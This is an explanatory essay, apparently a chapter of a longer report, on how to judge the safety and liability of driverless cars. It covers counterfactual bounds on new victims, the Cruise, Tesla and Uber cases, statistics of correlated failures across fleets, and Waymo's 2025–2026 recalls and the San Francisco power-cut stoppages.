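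A similar comparison could settle legal liability. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes the safety engineer Philip Koopman's proposal to ask whether an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have resolved the situation. If the automated vehicle did what that driver would have done to reduce the risk, its performance would create no liability. The rule is familiar and fairly predictable, but it could excuse a machine that failed to use abilities people lack, such as seeing in every direction at once.

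Simulations also hold other drivers' behaviour fixed, though Waymo conceded that people might misread an automated car or react to it differently (Claims Journal, 2021). Replaying human drivers' crashes with the machine driving instead can only reveal people it would have saved. Finding people the machine harmed but a human driver would have spared requires replaying the machine's own crashes with a model of a human driver.

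### What rates cannot reveal

Without such case-by-case evidence, crash rates alone leave the number of new victims uncertain. Suppose people would harm someone on 10 of 10,000 trips, and machines would do so on 2 of the same 10,000. Each trip has two possible outcomes, one with each kind of driver, but we only ever observe one of them. Let *b* be the number of trips on which the machine would harm someone and a human driver would not:

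| Trips | Safe with a human driver | Harm with a human driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with the machine | *b* | 2 − *b* | 2 |
| Safe with the machine | 9,990 − *b* | 8 + *b* | 9,998 |
| Total | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |

The totals are consistent with any value of *b* from 0 to 2. If *b* is 0, the machine spares eight people and harms nobody whom a human driver would have kept safe. If *b* is 2, it spares ten people but harms two whom a human driver would have kept safe. Eight fewer people are harmed in either case, so no amount of extra mileage could distinguish the two.

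Jin Tian and Judea Pearl gave the general result in *Probabilities of causation* (2000). If *m* is the machine's rate of harm and *h* is the human rate, the rate of new harm must lie between these limits:

max(0, *m* − *h*) ≤ rate of new harm ≤ min(*m*, 1 − *h*)

These limits assume that the two rates describe comparable trips, as they would if drivers were assigned at random. The value of *b* within these limits depends on whether machines and people fail on the same trips. If their failures were unrelated, *b* would be 1.998, so almost everyone harmed by the machine would be a new victim.

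Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 1,023 by the company's own baseline. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 182 new crashes that human drivers would have avoided, and from 841 to 1,023 prevented ones. Details of individual crashes can narrow the range. In 31 of the 45 crashes that Understanding AI examined, the Waymo car was either stationary or hit from behind while moving. If a human driver in the same position would also have been hit in those cases, and the same proportion held for all 182, the upper limit on new crashes would fall to about 57. This is a strong assumption because a human driver might not have stopped in the same place.

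Counting groups separately can raise the lower limit on the number of new victims. In the invented city, machines reduced total injuries from 150 to 70 but raised injuries to cyclists from 10 to 16. The totals alone are compatible with no new victims, but the cyclists' figures show that there must be at least six.

The same limits matter in court, where an injured person usually has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the injury. If a machine harmed people on 25 of 10,000 trips and human drivers did so on 10, at least 15 of the machine's 25 victims, or 60%, would have been safe with a human driver. If the machine harmed people on only 2 trips and human drivers on 10, that share could be anything from none to all. A lower average rate of harm therefore can neither defeat nor support a particular victim's claim that a human driver would have avoided the harm.

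Medical scans are easier to study than driving because a radiologist and a machine can read the same scan independently, but they can't both drive the same trip. With scans, researchers can fill in every cell of the table, including the number of cancers that only the machine missed.

### One pedestrian and two cars

Even a detailed reconstruction may not identify a single cause. For example, on the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

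Three events with different causes harmed the pedestrian. The robotaxi did not cause the first impact. It is debatable whether a careful driver would have avoided the second. Koopman has argued that such a driver would already have slowed for a pedestrian who was still in the road.

The cause of the dragging is clearer. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and not driven on without checking. The dragging therefore counts as new harm by the machine, even though a person started the sequence. But no one can cleanly divide the woman's injuries among the three events.

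Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone classifying the crash from those reports would have read that the robotaxi braked for a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. A method that depends on operators' descriptions therefore needs an independent check, such as video or a police report.

### One-third Tesla

Courts can divide responsibility by percentage, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was still legally the driver. When he reached for his dropped phone, the car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle.

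McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him or brake.

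In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Appeals from her court go to the Eleventh Circuit, which mainly reviews legal errors and does not retry the facts.

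The two sides were in effect using different counterfactuals. Tesla's case fits one in which Autopilot switched off an instant before the crash. McGee's foot would still have been on the accelerator, and the car would probably have hit the parked vehicle anyway. The plaintiffs' case depends on one in which he had never had Autopilot, and so might not have taken his eyes off the road to look for a phone.

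The jury's percentages are shares of fault, which have to add up to 100%, rather than estimates of causal effect. If the crash needed both a distracted driver and a system that encouraged his distraction, removing either would have prevented all of the harm, so their causal effects add up to more than 100%. Entering a third of a death in a safety comparison because a jury assigned a third of the fault would therefore be a mistake.

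### Blaming the nearest person

Tesla's defence placed all the responsibility on the person closest to the crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

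The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona had both human and technical causes. The test car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

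The safety driver had neglected her one job, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had few safeguards against inattention. The National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. A summary that records only the probable cause would omit Uber's role.

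Companies and officials have often misread a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration survey as showing that human error causes 94% of crashes, implying that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The survey covered 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in a chain of events, and assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. In its 2015 summary, the agency warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

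If a driver takes a badly marked bend too fast in the rain, the critical reason for the crash may be the driver's speed, although better markings could also have prevented it. Replacing the driver also doesn't remove every error that investigators assigned to drivers. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety re-examined crashes from the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). They estimated that cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they perceived hazards better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove as people do. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would also have to choose safer speeds and manoeuvres than people do.

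A doctor who signs off on an AI system's advice can end up in the same position as the safety driver. Suppose the system marks a scan as clear, a hurried radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. The hospital's record will show the radiologist's signature, but not whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the system or had enough time to question its advice.

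The system's output can also change how much people blame the doctor, even when the doctor's error and the patient's injury are the same. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had detected the abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too.

A hospital could learn more about what caused a missed tumour by having radiologists record their own reading of some scans before they see the system's. If a radiologist first noted a suspicious area and then dismissed it after the system called the scan clear, the system's advice very probably contributed to the miss. If the radiologist saw nothing either time, the system failed to help but probably did not cause the miss.

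## What do errors shared by many copies do to the statistics?

Correlated failures leave the average harm unchanged but concentrate much of it in a few very bad days, and a short record may include none of them. A fleet can then look much safer than it is, and the usual margins of error don't reflect this risk.

### The same average, with larger swings

Two tossed coins give one head on average. If someone glues them together so that they always show the same face, the average is still one head, but every toss now gives either none or two. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, doubles from 0.5 to 1.

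The same is true of N copies that each have a probability p of failing on a given day:

expected failures = N × p

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. It affects only the variance, but the formula multiplies it by N − 1, so even a tiny correlation matters in a large fleet.

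Engineers call the inputs on which a program fails its failure region. Salako and Zhao, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), explain that failures cluster when conditions lead a program into this region and keep it there. A sudden change in driving conditions, for example, could cause a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. All copies of a program have the same failure region, so the correlation between their failures depends on how many enter it at once. If the software misreads an unusual road sign, cars will fail one at a time as each passes such a sign, but a faulty map update could make hundreds fail within minutes.

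### A fleet that looks safer than it is

Suppose people in a city cause an average of 4 harmful failures a day, independently of one another. Then 4,000 copies of an AI system replace them and cause an average of 1 a day from unrelated faults. The copies also share a hidden fault. Each day there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that something triggers it and makes 2,000 copies fail at once.

| Failures per day | People | Fleet |
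|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1 + 2,000 × 1/2,000 = 2 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 + 2,000² × 1/2,000 × 1,999/2,000 = 2,000 |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 2 | 45 |

The fleet causes half as many failures as people do, but its daily variance is 500 times as large.

A single year's record is unlikely to show anything close to the true 50% reduction in failures. The chance that a year passes without the trigger is (1,999/2,000)^365, or 83%. In such a year the fleet has about 365 failures and people would have had about 1,460, a 75% reduction. If the trigger occurs once, the fleet has about 2,365 failures, 62% more than people would have had.

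A standard Poisson calculation makes the error worse by adding false precision. For a year without the trigger, it puts the 95% confidence interval for the reduction at 72% to 78%. The interval allows for chance variation in the failures that happened, but not for a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

If the trigger had a 1 in 667 chance of occurring each day, the fleet would be no safer than people, since both would average 4 failures a day. Yet the trigger would not occur in 58% of years, and those years would show the same 75% reduction in failures.

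Adding cars wouldn't solve this problem. A fleet of 8,000 would drive twice as far in a year, but if the trigger is something like a faulty update that reaches every car, there would still be only 365 days on which it could occur. The larger fleet would provide twice as much evidence about unrelated faults but hardly any more about the shared one.

### How much are 4,000 copies worth?

Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several people in one household. Relatives often vote alike, so four of them provide less information about the electorate than four strangers do. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

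design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ design effect

In these formulas, m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. If each day is a cluster of 4,000 copies and ρ is 0.001, the design effect is 1 + 3,999 × 0.001, or about 5. The day's data then give about as much information as data from 800 independent copies, and margins of error should be about 2.2 times (the square root of 5) as wide as they would be if all 4,000 were independent.

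As m grows, the effective size of a cluster approaches 1 ÷ ρ and can't exceed it. If ρ is 0.001, even a million copies would provide no more information in a day than 1,000 independent ones.

In the invented city, ρ is about 0.25, so the 4,000 copies provide about as much information as four independent ones. But someone who estimated ρ from a year without the trigger would get roughly zero and conclude that no correction was needed. The design effect can correct only for correlation that has appeared in the data, so it would miss a shared fault that nobody has seen.

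Researchers use the same formula when they test a language model several times on each task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to pairs of repeated runs, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies it to coding tests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains where the correlation comes from. An agent's results vary partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because the agent is inconsistent on the same task. If difficulty accounts for most of the variation, repeating a task adds little information.

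The correlation can be very high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent judgements would typically make the standard error nearly three times too small.

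Those figures are for one model judging the same item repeatedly, which is close to the worst case. Cars in a fleet mostly meet different situations, so their ρ should be far lower. But a thousand software agents all given the same misleading document would be much closer to the language-model experiment than to ordinary traffic.

### What the published margins of error assume

Waymo calculates the confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which assumes that crashes are independent. A plain Poisson calculation for 64 crashes also gives the interval that Teoh and colleagues report for Waymo's rate ratio, 0.25 to 0.40. Assuming independence is standard practice in road safety and is reasonable when crashes have little to do with one another, but it is less reasonable when one event involves several copies of the same system. For example, the Phoenix crash with two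 Waymo cars counts as two crash involvements but is only one independent event.

Waymo's results for common crashes would still show a difference from human drivers even with considerable clustering. With a design effect of 5, the interval around the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would widen from 60–75% to about 45–82%. The design effect would have to exceed roughly 20 for the interval to include zero difference. For the 82% reduction in injury crashes, which is based on more crashes, it would have to exceed 100. The interval for fatal crashes already includes zero difference.

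The right correction depends on what we want to know. If we want to know how Waymo's cars performed in five particular cities, differences between those cities are not a source of error. If we want to predict how the cars will perform in a sixth city, each city is a cluster, and adding millions of miles in the same five will help less than adding a smaller number in new ones. Likewise, each past software release is a cluster if we want to predict how the next one will perform.

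Waymo's figures show little sign of clustering by city. Its injury-crash rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The variation between cities is about 1.5 times what we would expect if they all had the same underlying rate, and chance alone would produce at least that much variation nearly one time in five. Correcting for this variation would hardly change the overall interval.

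Jang's insurance study, which includes many minor crashes, found much more variation. Jang estimated the variation within each city from the data instead of assuming a Poisson distribution, so Phoenix's own record got a weight of only 0.46, and Austin's only 0.12. Under the Poisson assumption, Jang's formula and estimated spread between cities would give weights of about 0.95 and 0.91. If the extra variation is real, an insurer who made that assumption would trust each city's record far too much. But some of the extra variation probably comes from errors in Jang's mileage estimates.

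The same problem affects Jang's comparison of software versions. The model estimates that the typical difference is a factor of about 1.5 between cities and 2.8 between versions. It also implies that the version involved in nearly all the crashes crashed about 14 times as often per mile as the one before it. This is hard to believe, and a more likely explanation is that the model lacked reliable mileage figures for each version.

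None of these studies estimates ρ for a driverless fleet. Waymo's downloadable files include mileage by city and by area within each city, so outsiders can check for clustering by place. The files aren't listed as including mileage by day or by software version, though comparing days and versions is the most likely way to reveal shared faults.

### When a clean record stops helping

An assessor who suspects that failures are correlated but can't measure the correlation can include that uncertainty in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable case. Its model has two unknowns, the probability that the system fails a test and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

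In the extreme case, every test has the same result. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing a test would then have a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether it took ten or ten million, so the tests after the first would provide no more information about the system.

Even a small suspicion of this kind limits what a clean record can establish. Return to the assessor who starts with 50% confidence that a fleet's rate of fatal involvement is at most a tenth of the human rate. Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that results on successive miles are positively correlated. In the least favourable case, that 5% goes to a fleet slightly worse than human drivers whose failures would all come together. After n million miles without a fatal involvement, the assessor's confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers should be at least:

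0.5 × e^(−0.0022n) ÷ [0.5 × e^(−0.0022n) + 0.45 × e^(−0.022n) + 0.05]

| Clean miles, millions | Confidence assuming independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 69% |
| 149 | 95% | 84% |
| 200 | 98% | 85% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |

With the doubt included, confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 85% and then falls, because even a very safe fleet should have been involved in a fatal crash after enough miles. A billion miles without one would begin to suggest that failures had no real chance to appear, rather than that the fleet drives well. Salako and Zhao suggest more ordinary explanations for such a record, including tests that were too easy and undetected failures.

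Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures count as evidence against strong clustering, so confidence can grow towards certainty as further miles accumulate, although each failure also means much more driving is necessary. Waymo's fatal crashes have been months apart, which is some evidence that such crashes don't cluster, but not evidence against a shared fault that nothing has triggered yet. The model also assumes the system stays the same, so it can't represent an update that adds a fault.

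### A model from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have long had to account for shared faults because reactors depend on backup equipment. Two pumps are not much safer than one if the same maintenance error disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to estimate its probability is the beta-factor model. According to PTC's engineering software help page *Beta Factor Model*, the model's central assumption is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

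Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two pumps each fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and β is 5%. The probability that both fail is:

(0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000009 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000051

That is about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the one in a million we would get by assuming independence. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so adding a third and fourth pump of the same kind would make the independent part negligible but leave the total at about 1 in 20,000.

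In the invented fleet, half of each copy's failures come from the shared trigger, so β is 0.5. But the trigger makes only half the copies fail, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes all 4,000 fail. To keep the fleet's average at 2 failures a day, the model's common cause would have to occur on 1 day in 4,000, and the variance would be 4,000 instead of 2,000.

More detailed models allow a shared fault to disable only some of the components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use two of these, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. An alpha-factor model gives separate probabilities for events that disable one component, two, three and so on. This kind of model suits a fleet better because a fault might affect only the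 cars in one city or the agents that use one tool.

Nuclear engineers can estimate these probabilities from records of past failures at many plants. The same mathematics is easy to apply to fleets of cars or agents, but the estimates need failure records from those fleets. Without them, β is an assumption, and analysts should repeat the calculation with several values to see how much the answer changes.

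### People have bad days too

Human errors are also correlated. Ice, fog, holidays and alcohol raise many drivers' risk at the same time, so correcting only the machine's figures for clustering would be unfair.

Basagaña, Escalera-Antezana and colleagues (2015), in *High Ambient Temperatures and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes in Catalonia, Spain*, studied 118,489 crashes, about 64 a day, that killed or injured someone in the warm months of 2000 to 2011. Within each year, the variance of the daily count was 2.3 to 3.1 times the mean, whereas independent crashes at a steady rate would give a ratio of 1. Much of the extra variation probably came from changes in traffic. Fridays, for example, averaged 72.5 crashes and Sundays 51.8. Heat waves raised the number of crashes by about 3%, and crashes linked to distraction, error or fatigue by about 8%.

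American road deaths follow a similar pattern. *QuickStats* (2017) gives an average of 103 deaths a day in 2015, with more at weekends. *Motor vehicle fatalities during Memorial Day weekends, 1981–2016* found 142 deaths a day over those weekends, compared with 132 a day one week earlier and 128 a day one week later.

These swings are real but small. If the underlying rate varies from day to day, the variance of the count is:

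variance = mean + mean² × (relative spread of the underlying rate)²

For Catalonia, this gives a relative spread of 14% to 18%. The same spread in the invented city would raise the variance of human failures from 4 to about 4.5. The fleet's variance is 2,000, which corresponds to a relative spread of more than 2,000%.

Shared training can produce another kind of common error. If every driving school taught people to check their mirrors badly, all drivers would have the same weakness, but the resulting crashes would happen every week and would already be included in the human average. A sudden failure by half the drivers in a city on an otherwise ordinary day has no obvious human equivalent.

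Some causes affect both people and machines. An ice storm may increase crashes for both, and comparing the two on the same days removes part of its effect. Causes that affect only one side, such as a software update, produce the correlation that matters most for the comparison.

### Which shared faults does a record reveal?

Not every shared fault stays hidden. If the fault in the invented fleet were smaller but more frequent, a year's record would reveal it:

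| Daily chance of the trigger | Copies that fail | Fleet's mean failures per day | Daily variance | Chance of a year without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 91% |

If the trigger had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring each day, it would occur about 36 times a year. The record would nearly always show a reduction of about 40% to 60%, and analysts could tell from the unusually variable daily counts that an ordinary Poisson interval was too narrow. The correlation would make the estimate less precise but not badly misleading.

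Waymo's record should not be dismissed merely because its cars share software. Faults that often cause several crashes at once would already have raised its crash rate, which is still well below that of human drivers. The remaining concern is rare faults that cause many crashes at once.

The rule of three puts a limit on such faults. After T days without a shared failure, the daily chance of one is below 3 ÷ T with 95% confidence, so for a failure that would affect a given number of copies:

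highest hidden average per day = 3 × copies affected ÷ T

After a year without a shared failure, a fault that makes 10 copies fail could still be adding up to 0.08 failures a day on average, and one that makes 2,000 fail could be adding up to 16, four times the human total. The city would need 2,000 days (five and a half years) without a shared failure, and with no updates that might introduce a new fault, to be confident that the larger fault didn't make the fleet worse than people.

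### What to report beside the average

The average is still the right estimate of how many people will be harmed in the long run. But two fleets with the same average can have very different risks of disaster, so a safety report should include a few other figures.

One way to check whether failures cluster is to calculate the ratio of variance to mean for daily or weekly counts, alongside mileage for the same periods and for each software version. A ratio well above 1 is a sign of clustering. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if there are enough events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed monthly counts of AI incidents with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, a ratio of 1.2, and concluded that they were close to Poisson. But with so few incidents, the underlying rate could vary by nearly 60% from month to month and still produce that ratio.

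A report should also give the largest number of copies that have failed from the same cause, including failures that hurt nobody. If an update makes 300 cars stop in the road and no one hits them, the crash count doesn't change, but the event shows that one fault can affect 300 cars.

The size of the largest plausible single event is the hardest figure to estimate, because it may be far larger than anything on record. An operator can estimate it from the number of copies running at once, the share that one trigger could reach, and the chance that each failure harms someone. Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road at the busiest hour, a fault affects the fifth that are crossing junctions, and 1 in 50 of those failures injures someone. The estimate is 3,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 12 injury crashes within minutes. If the fault also affects cars that reach a junction later, the total depends on how quickly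 the operator can stop the fleet.

The operator should state how likely such an event is and what evidence supports that estimate. If the only evidence is a year without one, the report should give the upper limit of 3 in 365, not zero. Tests that deliberately trigger faults can provide better evidence, as can a design that prevents one update from reaching every copy at once.

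## What has happened when many copies failed at once?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls for faults in software running on all or nearly all of its driverless fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in the same period, its cars stalled nearly 1,600 times in eleven hours. These failures caused few known collisions, but they blocked fire crews, buses and an ambulance, and crash rates include almost none of that harm.

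### The same defect in every car

A latent defect is a fault that stays hidden until particular conditions expose it. The defect that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall appeared around school buses.

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December 2025, explains why some of its cars did not. Waymo had programmed them to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on.

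The software release reached 3,067 cars, most of them in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the incident. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The formal recall came three weeks after the last update, so nobody had to bring a car in.

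The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which had opened an investigation in October, so twelve citations in eight weeks is about one per 1.3 million miles. The police do not catch every offence, but a fault this rare could easily go undetected in a test of a few hundred thousand miles.

Incidents continued after Waymo began its repair. Austin's school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo said the problem was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars running the old software.

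The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus. A repair to the August software could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, which set the car moving.

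The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the recorded incidents came after it. The later period contains several times as many school days as the earlier one, so most incidents would have come after the update even if it had halved the rate. But a complete repair should have brought the number of later incidents close to zero. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026.

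### Floods, roadworks and a police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove into it. The water swept the car into a creek, and crews took four days to recover it, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the defect may have been present for four years.

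Waymo restricted the whole fleet that same day with weather controls and map changes, as it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had no permanent repair by 11 May, when NHTSA, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), asked for an amended report describing one. An earlier warning had come on 4 April, when another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in the same city. The recall report's chronology does not include that incident.

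Freeway construction zones proved harder for Waymo. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars responded to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger on a similar ride in May said the car went through the cones "and then sped up straight away" (Johns, 2026, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*).

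In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered freeway construction zones in May because the software either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated its cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The improvement did not last. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. After California's ban and the nationwide halt to freeway rides, Waymo filed a new recall for 4,488 cars. It treats this defect as separate from the one it repaired in June, although the cars' behaviour looks much the same from outside.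 The June update evidently fixed only some of the causes.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, this one over a crash on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic by hand had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

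| Defect | Cars affected | Events on record | Known harm | From first known event to software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations by mid-November 2025, and later incidents | No collisions by the time of the recall | 8 weeks, but incidents continued |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 in the recall report | Empty car swept away | Restrictions the same day, but no permanent repair by 11 May 2026 |
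| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | No collisions listed | 11 weeks |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No collisions or injuries | No permanent repair by 20 November 2026 |
| Losing track of an officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 | One collision | 26 weeks |

Waymo restricted its fleet within hours or days, but took weeks or months to repair the software. The number of cars affected rose by 46% between the first recall and the last two. A defect shared by every copy reaches more streets as the fleet grows, even if the software gets no worse.

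### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

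A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose assistants can answer ten requests a minute and cars normally send eight, so every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the number of requests to twelve a minute, a backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait twelve minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote assistants it has for each car.

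Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at a dark junction, but it became a problem because hundreds of cars depended on the same group of people. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment and acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had to adapt them to the size of its present fleet. Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to come from a software failure in the cars.

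### Cars or stoppages?

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages and had a total of 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, an average of 1.9 stoppages per car. Some cars may have stopped many times while others never did. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing on 2 March 2026 mistakenly gives the number of stoppages as the number of stalled robotaxis, which it puts at over 1,500.

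The commission defines a stoppage as an event that lasts at least 120 seconds and leaves the car unable to proceed without outside help. Not all 1,593 stoppages happened at dark signals, since Waymo's count also includes cars held up by other drivers or ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63, but some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so probably fewer than 63 blocked a road until somebody moved them.

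These figures don't show how long the cars were stopped. The total must be more than 53 hours, which is what it would be if every stoppage had lasted exactly two minutes.

### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city's records give a better idea of the harm. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's streets and buses, found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the 42 involved emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases from fire department records.

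At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units through. This was well before the surge in requests, so the backlog does not explain every problem that day. Later, a stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A third Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher trying to get the car removed was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first warned operators to avoid the area.

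Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city had a similar problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo. On the night of the power cut, Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

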